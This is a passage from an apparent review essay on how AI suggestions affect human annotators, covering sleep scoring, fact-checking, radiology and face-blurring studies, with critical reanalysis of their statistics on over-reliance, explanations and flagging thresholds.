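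Scorer 5 told the researchers that the AI had marked 95% of the arousals correctly, which Kraft and colleagues see as misplaced trust. The figure was about right for the share of arousals the AI found, which was 96% of those in the consensus, but about two thirds of the AI's marks were false by the same standard. People who judge an AI by how rarely it misses something may pay too little attention to its false alarms.

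### Attitudes to AI in a large experiment

Eight scorers are too few to show what kind of person relies heavily on AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied this question with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Experts had already established the right answers.

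The experiment varied three things independently, which made eight groups. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, because the first three were part of the experiment.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a figure | Mark it as incorrect, or also enter the right value | 66% without the extra step, 68% with it |
| First three suggestions | All correct or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
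| Pay | Standard payment, or a chance of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful difference |

Beck and colleagues also measured two kinds of mistake:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected / all correct suggestions

These resemble over-reliance and under-reliance, but participants did not first answer on their own. Undercorrection therefore includes both mistakes that a person would have missed anyway and mistakes where the AI changed the person's mind.

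The extra work of correcting each suggestion they rejected made people readier to accept suggestions, but there is no sign that it made their judgments worse overall. In the abstract, Beck and colleagues stress that requiring a correction reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. But people also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher (p = 0.028). Four of the seven figures were wrong, so the rate of rejecting correct figures must have fallen by more than the rate of accepting wrong ones rose. In a regression that also accounted for people's characteristics and the time they spent, the requirement made no difference to accuracy.

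It is more surprising that the first three suggestions had no effect, because people who see an AI fail at the start might distrust it afterwards. Participants may have judged each table on its own, or arrived with opinions about AI too firm for three examples to change. The bonus may have failed because it was small and only one person in ten could win it, or because people were already trying their best.

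Accuracy did vary with participants' opinions about AI. A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but accepted fewer wrong ones and were more accurate overall. This remained true after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics.

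The experiment provides limited evidence about sceptics in general. Attitudes were available for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants and could not be randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed from other participants in other ways. No group worked without suggestions, so the sceptics could have been better at reading emissions tables even without AI. The AI was also wrong on four of the seven scored tables, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to reject its suggestions.

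That last point could reverse the result, because scepticism is most useful when the AI makes many mistakes. Suppose a sceptic judges 70% of suggestions correctly, whether they are right or wrong, while an enthusiast correctly judges 60% of wrong suggestions and 80% of right ones. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, the sceptic is correct 70% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the sceptic is still correct 70% of the time, but the enthusiast is correct 78% of the time.

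People's stated trust also predicts their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Those who reported less reliance used the evidence behind the advice more, and one explained that they had to check the AI's claims because they did not trust it. If this is typical, sceptics may do better partly because they check more, and a project could ask everyone to check without selecting for sceptics.

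### Radiologists who gain and radiologists who lose

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) tested the common expectation that AI helps beginners more than experienced professionals. In the study, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. They estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, was present. The AI showed its own probabilities but gave no explanation. A radiologist's error was the distance between their estimate and a reference probability.

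Averaged over all the findings, AI's effect on radiologists' errors ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these changes could noticeably alter a radiologist's rank. The effect varied more when radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, from an increase of 8.9 points to a decrease of 5.6.

Some of this variation is random error, so Yu and colleagues adjusted the estimates to reduce that error. They then split the radiologists in half by how much they had gained. The half that gained more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Sorting people by their results guarantees a gap like this, so its size is an estimate of how well a perfect predictor could have separated them.

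Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools were poor predictors of how much radiologists gained from AI assistance, whether tested separately or together. With all three combined, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. The AI's accuracy on each case mattered far more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average, but in the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, their performance fell by 17 points.

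### Whether weaker annotators gain most

Unaided skill is a more direct measure than experience, and weaker annotators do have more room to improve.

Annotators who score lowest without AI can seem to gain the most from it even when it has no effect, because of regression to the mean. Suppose 100 annotators all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each labels 50 items alone. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and the lowest-scoring quarter would average about 62%. If they all then label 50 similar items with a useless AI, that quarter will average about 70%, because its bad luck won't carry over. It will seem to have gained eight points from the AI, and the highest-scoring quarter will seem to have lost eight.

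The illusion remains even when the AI is useful. If it really adds five points to everyone's accuracy, the lowest quarter of annotators will seem to gain 13 points and the highest quarter will seem to lose 3. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI helps weak annotators and harms strong ones.

The false gain comes from using one noisy score both to decide who is weak and to calculate how much they gained. Yu and colleagues avoided this by split sampling, which uses separate sets of cases for the two steps. In the example, a researcher would rank annotators by their first 25 unaided items and calculate their gains from the other 25. Someone who was unlucky on the first 25 is no more likely than anyone else to be unlucky on the rest, so the false gain disappears.

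When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided error and their gain from AI on the same cases, each additional point of error was associated with an additional gain of 0.36 points, a highly significant association. With split sampling, which uses separate cases for the two measurements, the association was no longer significant, nor was it significant for any of the 15 findings after they corrected for the number of tests. Measuring skill on fewer cases also makes a real association look weaker, but they adjusted for that.

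Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it. With assistance, the average error was about 8 points for those with the smallest unaided errors and about 15 points for those with the largest.

This is good evidence against assuming that weak performers gain most, but it does not show that they never do. The AI in this experiment reduced the average radiologist's error by less than a tenth of a point, so there was little benefit for weak performers to get a larger share of. An AI that clearly outperforms everyone should still help the weakest most if people follow it to a similar degree.

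Other medical studies are inconclusive. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists showed some of the largest increases in correct diagnoses. But the overall rise in accuracy, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was not statistically significant, and all the radiologists did the assisted reading second. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of research on three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

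A meta-analysis of fracture detection, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, compared how well junior and senior doctors performed with AI. Seniority made no significant difference by itself, but junior doctors did worse than senior doctors once the analysis adjusted for the type of scan. Because this compares their performance with AI rather than how much AI improved it, junior doctors could still have gained more.

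Very small studies are especially easy to misread. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years' experience improved significantly with AI, while one with 15 years' experience and a better unaided score did not. The researchers suggest that the better performer had less room to improve. That is possible, but regression to the mean would also make this result more likely, and two people can differ for many other reasons.

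Without a reliable predictor, Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to the AI on representative cases before deciding who should use it. An annotation project could do the same using items with known answers, but a short test would not be enough. For an annotator who is right about 70% of the time, a test with 100 items in each condition measures the gain with a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a true gain of five points could easily look like a loss.

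## What the assistant shows, when it shows it and how much it flags

Projects can choose whether the AI tool shows its verdict or only the evidence for it, whether its suggestions appear before or after annotators decide for themselves, and how many doubtful items it flags. They have no reliable way to pick annotators who will use AI well. The evidence that showing verdicts causes over-reliance is fairly strong. The evidence on timing is weaker, because the main experiment used a different recording for each condition.

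### Giving people the items the AI is unsure about

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it helps, they may still be less accurate than the AI even with good assistance. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences and individual raters on 75.1%, measured against the majority label of three other people with special training in fact-checking. An assisted rater would have had to gain more than 12 points to match the AI, so the researchers first looked for sentences on which people were already more accurate than the AI.

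They used the AI's confidence to find them. This was always between 50% and 100% because each of the AI's repeated runs could reach one of only two verdicts. The AI was right more often when its confidence was higher. Raters were also less accurate on the low-confidence sentences, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's.

The combined system kept the AI's label whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided raters' vote 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement. The size of the gain follows from a simple formula:

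gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

The gain here is 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points. It is small because people judged only 15% of the sentences, but sending them more would eventually have lowered the system's accuracy, which would have been 80.6% if they had judged every sentence.

The method depends on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident, and on people not failing on the same items as the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored the system on, which slightly inflates the result. But the system also beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs below 74%, so the gain does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

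### Evidence without a verdict

The AI is worse than human raters on the 280 difficult sentences, so its assistance could easily do harm there. To test this, Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different version of the AI's output.

Only one of the nine versions raised accuracy significantly. It showed search results and passages quoted from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. The table compares it with no assistance and with a version that added the reasoning and verdicts:

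| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One chart caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, and the split between right and wrong verdicts also implies 67.3%. The gain from evidence is therefore about six points, rather than the four implied by the caption.

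Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts together made raters about 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, the improvement added 8.9 points and the harm subtracted 6.5, leaving a net gain of 2.5 points that was not statistically significant.

The likely explanation is that fact-checking involves both finding relevant passages and deciding whether they support the sentence. When the AI only quotes evidence, it does much of the finding but leaves the decision to the rater, so the quotes could still be useful even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. When the AI gives a verdict with reasons, it makes the decision too, and a rater who might have noticed that a passage did not support the sentence can accept the AI's account of it instead.

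Search results without the selected quotes did not help. Raters who saw these results were right 68.7% of the time, even though they spent longer on each sentence than any other group. Selecting the relevant passages therefore seems to be an important part of how the assistant helps. None of the nine versions saved time over working unaided.

Telling raters that the AI was unsure did not prevent over-reliance. The AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, so every confidence figure raters saw was low. Yet when the AI was wrong, raters who saw verdicts with confidence figures did significantly worse than unaided raters, whether or not they also saw evidence and reasoning. A verdict alone caused no significant drop. But on this point the researchers compared each version only with unaided raters, so a verdict alone may be no safer than the other versions.

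Another version imitated a debate by showing two complete AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. It neither misled raters when the AI's own verdict was wrong nor helped them when that verdict was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below that of unaided raters. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as the next longest, so many raters may have ignored it.

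The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, uncorrected for testing nine versions, and the evidence version was not significantly better than most of the others. Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a bonus of an hour's pay for raters who reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, which was not significant. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001).

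The best display also depends on which items people receive. The version with verdicts was 6.7 points better than evidence alone when the AI was right and about 19 points worse when it was wrong. If those differences held for other sentences, verdicts would be the better choice when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays outperformed evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But where it was most confident, the AI also outperformed assisted raters, so a project would do better to use its label directly for those sentences.

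They also collected more ratings with the evidence version, about six per sentence, and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences and raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, with nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI alone.

Evidence probably does not account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% figure used votes from the first round of the study, while the later experiment was open to people who had already taken part and practised the task. In a third round, the system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no assistance.

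### Why reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing

Jain and colleagues cite several papers, including *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations or confidence figures did not reliably help people judge when to trust an AI and sometimes increased over-reliance. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people recognise the AI's mistakes. Explanations that argued for more than one answer reduced over-reliance, but people also accepted less of the AI's good advice. The debate version had a similar problem.

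Changing the format of an explanation may not help if it still points to an answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and participants from Prolific used AI suggestions to make decisions about tutoring. Some saw only the AI's label, while others saw written reasoning or highlighted passages. When the AI was wrong, people made more mistakes with its suggestions than without them, whatever the format. In most formats, Prolific participants followed wrong suggestions more often than tutors did, but the two groups did not differ significantly when shown written reasoning.

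An AI can also steer people without stating a final answer. Shi and colleagues describe a question about a Danish film director where the model had filled in some intermediate facts. Three assisted raters each built on a different fact, such as the name and birth year of an early filmmaker, and arrived at three different wrong directors. The model had suggested the right name to one of them in the first round, at 60% confidence, but the second round of questions led away from it. One of three unaided raters found the right answer, after almost ten minutes.

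Shi and colleagues chose this example from the questions with the largest effects, so it shows that such effects are possible but not how common they are. It also shows that a display can still influence raters when it hides the verdict. Raters can check a quoted passage against its source, whereas a filled-in intermediate answer already gives them a conclusion.

### Explanations in the sleep study

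The sleep study's results are often more favourable to explanations. Kraft and colleagues report that explained suggestions improved performance by about 30% over unexplained ones when scorers saw them in a second check. All eight scorers worked with suggestions from the start and in a second check, with and without explanations each time.

To compare the conditions, Kraft and colleagues divided the F1 of the scorer and AI together by the F1 of the AI alone on the same recording:

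relative F1 = team F1 / AI F1

The scores below use the clinic's labels as the standard. Times are medians, and those for second checks include the unaided first pass.

| When suggestions appeared | Explanations | Team F1 | AI F1 | Relative F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second check | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| Second check | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |
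| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |

The 30% is the increase in the relative score, which is the teams' F1 divided by the AI's, from 0.69 to 0.90. The teams' own F1 was only 13% higher with explanations, at 0.59 instead of 0.52. The AI did worse on the recording with explanations, and dividing by its lower score raises the ratio by a further 14%. About half of the reported improvement is therefore due to the AI's lower score.

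Kraft and colleagues divide the team's score by the AI's to allow for differences between recordings. This works only if the team's score is proportional to the AI's, which is unlikely when scorers also find arousals themselves. Suppose a scorer ignores the AI and gets an F1 of 0.55 on both recordings. The relative score would be 0.83 on the recording with explanations and 0.73 on the other, so explanations would appear to improve it by 14% even though the scorer never used them.

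The remaining difference of 0.07 in F1 might also come from the recordings. Each condition had its own recording, which all eight scorers used. Randomizing the order of the conditions could balance out tiredness and learning, but could not separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the patient's sleep.

The researchers had tried to choose recordings on which the AI performed similarly. On the two used for second checks, its F1 was almost the same over the whole night, but not in the hours before 1 a.m., the only part that people scored.

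The 30% difference had a p-value of 0.047 after correction for multiple tests, which is evidence that the eight scorers differed between the two conditions in a consistent direction. But the test cannot distinguish an effect of the explanations from an effect of the recordings. The researchers could have separated the two by swapping the recordings between conditions for half of the scorers.

When suggestions appeared from the start, team F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58). The relative score still favoured explanations, though not significantly, because the AI was again weaker on the explained recording. Averaged over both timings, team F1 was almost the same with explanations (0.565) as without (0.55).

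Explanations seem to have made scorers more willing to accept suggestions. In the second check, scorers generally added more marks when the suggestions came with explanations, which would tend to bring them closer to the clinic's labels even if they didn't check carefully. Kraft and colleagues caution that a high relative score may reflect trust or compliance instead of improvement. They report separate results for explained and unexplained suggestions only against the clinic's labels, so those results can't be used to tell whether explanations helped scorers match the consensus.

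### Totals, time and what scorers preferred

Kraft and colleagues also compared each scorer's total number of arousals with the clinic's. Scorers typically counted 14% too few arousals after an explained second check, compared with 43% too few when they saw unexplained suggestions from the start. Across all four conditions, second checks reduced the undercount by an average of 24 percentage points.

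A second check was likely to raise the total, because scorers seldom deleted a mark. On average, their final total was 154 marks, of which only 88 matched the clinic's. The total was still close to the clinic's 160 because missed arousals and false ones offset each other in the count.

The result here also depends on the choice of standard. Measured against the scorers' consensus, the average scorer marked about 40% too many arousals before the second check and roughly twice the correct number after it. A second check brings totals closer to the truth only if scorers really do mark too few arousals. The comparison with assistance from the start also involves different recordings, and there are no unaided totals for the recordings scored with assistance from the start.

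Second checks and explanations added time much more clearly than they added accuracy. Second checks took about twice as long as assistance from the start, and explanations roughly doubled the time again. Some of the extra time for explanations may be temporary, since the protocol required scorers to engage with them and people sped up once they understood what they were looking at. Going through a recording twice will always take longer, even for someone familiar with the tool.

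Six of the eight scorers preferred having suggestions from the start, and one cited confidence and speed. Another said this was easier for experienced scorers but somewhat tempting for newcomers. Scorers also preferred explanations. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the usefulness of explained suggestions at 9.0 and unexplained ones at 7.4. Their trust was 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without, and their confidence in their own unaided scoring was 8.4.

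Those ratings matter for adoption, but they are a poor guide to accuracy or speed. One scorer said that explanations made their work much faster. This was true when suggestions appeared from the start, but in the second check the scorer took about twice as long with explanations as without.

Explanations also showed scorers that the model relied most on breathing and pulse rather than the brain waves that define an arousal. Some scorers noticed that the AI used different signals from a human scorer, and one suggested giving brain waves more priority. Such feedback could help developers improve a model even if explanations do little for the person using it.

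### Judging before seeing a suggestion

When the AI is used as a second check, annotators commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied cognitive forcing, their term for such methods of making people think before accepting advice. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary, people often followed even wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the decision deliberately. An annotator who has already given an answer can see when the AI disagrees and has a reason to find out why.

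Many experiments have participants answer before they see the AI's prediction, but don't test whether this helps. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a common design called the judge-advisor system, in which every participant answers once before seeing the prediction and again afterwards. To measure the benefit of answering first, an experiment also needs a second group who see the prediction immediately.

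How much answering first protects people probably depends on how sure they are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. Answering first may therefore help confident people resist good advice as well as bad, so its value depends on whether their confidence is justified.

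Asking people to reflect may work better than only asking them to answer first. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people used an AI to help predict diabetes. Explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. Most results for explanations alone are less encouraging, though this experiment tested prediction rather than annotation.

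Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may protect annotators less from its errors when they are searching for events. A fact-checker who has labeled a sentence "inaccurate" would have to change that judgment to accept a wrong suggestion. But a sleep scorer who leaves a stretch of a recording blank may have considered an arousal and rejected it, or may never have noticed anything there. If the AI then suggests an arousal, the scorer often has no earlier decision to reconsider.

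This would explain why scorers in the second checks kept almost all of their own marks but accepted many suggestions that were wrong by the consensus standard.

### Flagging many candidates or only a few

An AI that detects events or objects usually gives each possible match a confidence score and flags those above a threshold. A low threshold catches more of the real ones but raises more false alarms. Two versions with the same F1 score can therefore leave annotators with very different work, either rejecting wrong suggestions or searching for what the AI missed.

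*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) tested how the amount an AI flags affects the work of 78 professional annotators, who marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. Missing a face in even one frame can reveal who the person is, so recall matters more than precision. Of the three groups of 26 annotators, one worked unaided, one started with boxes from a "restrained" AI that flagged few faces, and one started with boxes from a "zealous" AI that flagged many.

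In the main part of the experiment, each person annotated the same 24 videos. Every video lasted 30 seconds and contained 900 frames.

| | Unaided | AI that flags few | AI that flags many |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, F1 | – | 0.934 | 0.909 |
| Final annotations, F1 | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.968 |
| Average time per video | 63 min | 55 min | 44 min |

Annotators with the zealous AI took 20% less time than those with the restrained one and had significantly higher recall. The two groups' final F1 scores were almost equal, so the first group probably left slightly more false boxes, but an extra blurred patch is much less serious than a visible face. Both groups were more accurate than either unaided annotators or their own AI.

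The zealous AI saved time because removing a false box is much easier than adding a missing one. The tool linked boxes across frames, so an annotator could delete a false face from the whole video with two clicks. Annotators had to draw a missing face by hand and adjust it in frame after frame as the person moved. The advantage was clear in videos with two or more faces but not significant in videos with about one. Annotators already had a tool that filled in a face's position between two frames, and it handled a single face well.

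Less experienced annotators benefited more clearly from the zealous AI, which made both novices and veterans faster and raised their recall compared with similar annotators working unaided. The restrained AI significantly improved only the veterans' performance. When Xu and colleagues later removed the assistance, the restrained group was the one that did worse.

The two AIs differed in more than the number of flags. The researchers had aimed for equal F1 scores, but the zealous AI turned out to be less accurate on its own, which makes its users' results more impressive. But it also used a face tracker that the researchers had designed for human reviewers, while the restrained AI used an existing tracker built to work without them.

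That design probably saved time too. In pilot tests, annotators had spent most of their effort on a small share of bad suggestions, such as duplicate boxes and faces that appeared for only a few frames. The new tracker removed duplicates and any face it had followed for fewer than ten frames. Lowering the threshold of an ordinary tool without these filters might save much less time. Xu and colleagues also piloted labels for "certain" and "uncertain" suggestions, but dropped them because the labels confused annotators and complicated the task.

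Another weakness of the comparison with unaided work is that the reference standard combined equal numbers of manual and AI-assisted annotations, which an expert then refined. If the AI's boxes influenced the standard, the assisted groups' scores may be slightly too high. The time savings do not depend on the standard.

### When extra false alarms do harm

Flagging more candidates improves accuracy only if annotators discard enough of the wrong ones. Take the earlier example of an annotator who finds 60 of 100 true events and adds 20 false marks, for an F1 of 0.67. Suppose a restrained AI suggests 10 of the events they missed and 5 new false ones, while a zealous AI suggests 30 missed events and 60 false ones. The final F1 depends on what the annotator keeps:

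| What the annotator keeps | AI that flags few | AI that flags many |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of correct suggestions and 10% of wrong ones | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| All suggestions | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The careful annotator does best with the AI that flags more. The annotator who accepts every suggestion gains nothing from the extra flags, because the additional false marks cancel out the benefit of finding 30 more events. An annotator who keeps 90% of the correct suggestions does better with this AI if they discard at least about 40% of the wrong ones.

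This assumes that F1 is the right measure. Someone who accepts every suggestion still reaches a recall of 0.90 with the zealous AI, compared with 0.70 with the restrained one. The higher recall could be worth 60 extra false marks when the task is blurring faces, but not when the marks determine whether a patient receives treatment.

Kraft and colleagues set their sleep AI to flag many candidates because, like Xu and colleagues, they expected people to remove the false alarms. They chose its threshold using F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. But the scorers did not filter the suggestions well, and scorer 5 hardly filtered them at all.

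In the sleep tool, knowing which suggestions were wrong was harder than rejecting them. Most people can see at a glance whether a box contains a face, but even experienced sleep scorers often disagree about what counts as an arousal. Ease of rejection cannot explain the different results, because sleep scorers could reject a suggestion by ignoring it, which takes even less effort than deleting a box that doesn't contain a face.

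The effort involved also differed. Adding a missing face takes a lot of work, whereas a sleep scorer only has to mark where an arousal begins, which can be quicker than checking a doubtful suggestion. Four of the eight scorers wanted a higher threshold, three thought it was about right and one wanted it lower. One of the four who wanted it higher said false suggestions caused delays, and another preferred adding a few forgotten arousals to removing many false ones.

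Raising the threshold from 0.11 to 0.29 would also have made the AI itself more accurate, increasing its F1 against the consensus from 0.51 to 0.59, although Kraft and colleagues chose 0.29 after seeing the test results. They did not test scorers with the higher threshold. Using it would have spared people like scorer 5 many false marks, but might also have hidden real arousals that more careful scorers would have accepted.

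## Training, practice and the loss of practice

An AI display that helps an annotator at first may not help them months later. "Training" can mean practice at the task, instruction about where the AI fails, or the habits people form by working with the AI. In one fact-checking study, the benefit of assistance on hard sentences disappeared once raters had more practice, and the fullest display made them less accurate. Teaching people where an AI fails has worked in some experiments and not in others, and the evidence is mixed on whether using AI erodes unaided skill.

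### Practised fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues ran a third round of their experiment with the same pool of Prolific raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. One group worked unaided and three saw different versions of the AI's output, with about 470 people in each group. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, their accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second round.

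On those 280 sentences, search results and quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference to raters' accuracy. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters in the same round (p = 0.004). But over the whole set of sentences, assisted raters did better than unaided ones.

The AI's evidence probably stopped helping because practised raters could find good passages themselves. Working alone, they were about as accurate (74.1%) as the second-round raters had been with the evidence (73.3%).

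The harm from the full display follows from the break-even formula. Second-round raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts averaged 69.8% accuracy on these sentences (86% when the AI was right and about 45% when it was wrong). If practised raters follow the AI to the same degree, they will also average 69.8%, however good they are alone. Someone who would have scored 67.3% alone would then gain 2.5 points, while someone who would have scored 74.1% would lose 4.3.

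Practice therefore raises the accuracy an AI needs before its verdicts are worth showing. With the same figures, the break-even point is 54% for the less practised raters and 71% for the practised ones. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences, which is between the two. Assistance still helped over the whole set because the AI was right 87.7% of the time there, above both break-even points.

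Jain and colleagues do not report how individual raters progressed, so some of the rise in unaided accuracy between the rounds could have come from weaker raters dropping out rather than from practice. The grouping also changed, because raters could join more than one group in the third round but only one in the second.

The mix of sentences also changed. Second-round raters saw only the 611 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. Third-round raters saw all 1,918, including many easy ones that the AI almost always got right. They may have learned to trust the AI on the easy sentences and then followed it too readily on the hard ones.

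The harm from the full display is better established than the claim that evidence stopped helping. The published coefficients suggest that the benefit of evidence fell by only about one standard error between the rounds, which could easily be chance. The rise in majority-vote accuracy is also uncertain, because the paper reports 85.8% for the third round but gives the first-round figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

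Experience can make people better at resisting wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

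### Teaching people where the AI fails

In principle, annotators could learn in advance which AI suggestions to distrust. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested such lessons with people who judged whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. The AI gave its answer with a confidence score and drew a box around any light it detected.

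To decide what to teach, the researchers first recorded 25 people doing the task with and without the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar photographs on which people would have done better by using the AI's answer more often or less often. A language model described each group, for example as clear highways at night.

Each of the ten lessons began with one photograph from a group. The participant judged it and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw a description of the group, advice to use or ignore the AI for that group, and how accurate people and the AI were on it. At the end, participants repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

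The researchers also tried showing the advice on screen during the task itself, and repeated most of the experiment with multiple-choice questions, using GPT-3.5 as the assistant. About 50 people took part in each arm of the experiment. The accuracy scores were:

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
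| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, with advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| After practice with feedback only | 80.4% | Not tested |

On the traffic lights, people who had taken the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who used the AI without them (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They were also faster, at 5.9 seconds per photograph compared with 7.8. Everyone had seen a card listing the AI's accuracy overall and on several types of photograph, so the lessons helped beyond what the card provided.

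It is less clear whether the descriptions of the AI's weak spots helped. People in the last row of the table judged example photographs and learned the right answers, but saw no descriptions. Their improvement was not significant, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the full lessons' advantage over this group was only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment can't separate the effect of instruction about the AI from that of practice with feedback.

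When people who had taken the lessons also saw the advice on screen, they clicked to use the AI's answer on 66.5% of the photographs instead of 25.5%, but they were no more accurate.

The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was partly because the AI did much better than people, and partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote in its explanations that it could not answer, so people could already tell when to distrust it.

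A simpler kind of instruction is a warning beside items of a kind the AI often gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 online workers in the experiment mentioned earlier, which covered fake hotel reviews, satellite images and birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with warnings. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves, so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only three of ten items from two groups chosen to be difficult. The warnings gave the AI's accuracy on those groups.

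People who saw the warnings were about 14 points more accurate than people working alone on the reviews, and about 8 points more accurate on the birds. Accuracy did not differ significantly on the satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time without help. Comparing people who saw the warnings with people who saw only the AI's answers isolates the effect of the warnings, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those two groups on any task.

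The warnings did help with one group of birds, two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, while people who also saw the warnings did not. On the difficult hotel reviews, the warnings had no significant effect, perhaps because people did not know how to use them. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite of its answer would be right 80% of the time, but participants apparently did not do this.

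Even good instruction may need practice before it works. Among people who saw warnings, fitted trends show accuracy rising over the 30 items by about 18 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. Cabrera and colleagues found such a trend only in these two groups, and it is tentative because each group had only about 25 people.

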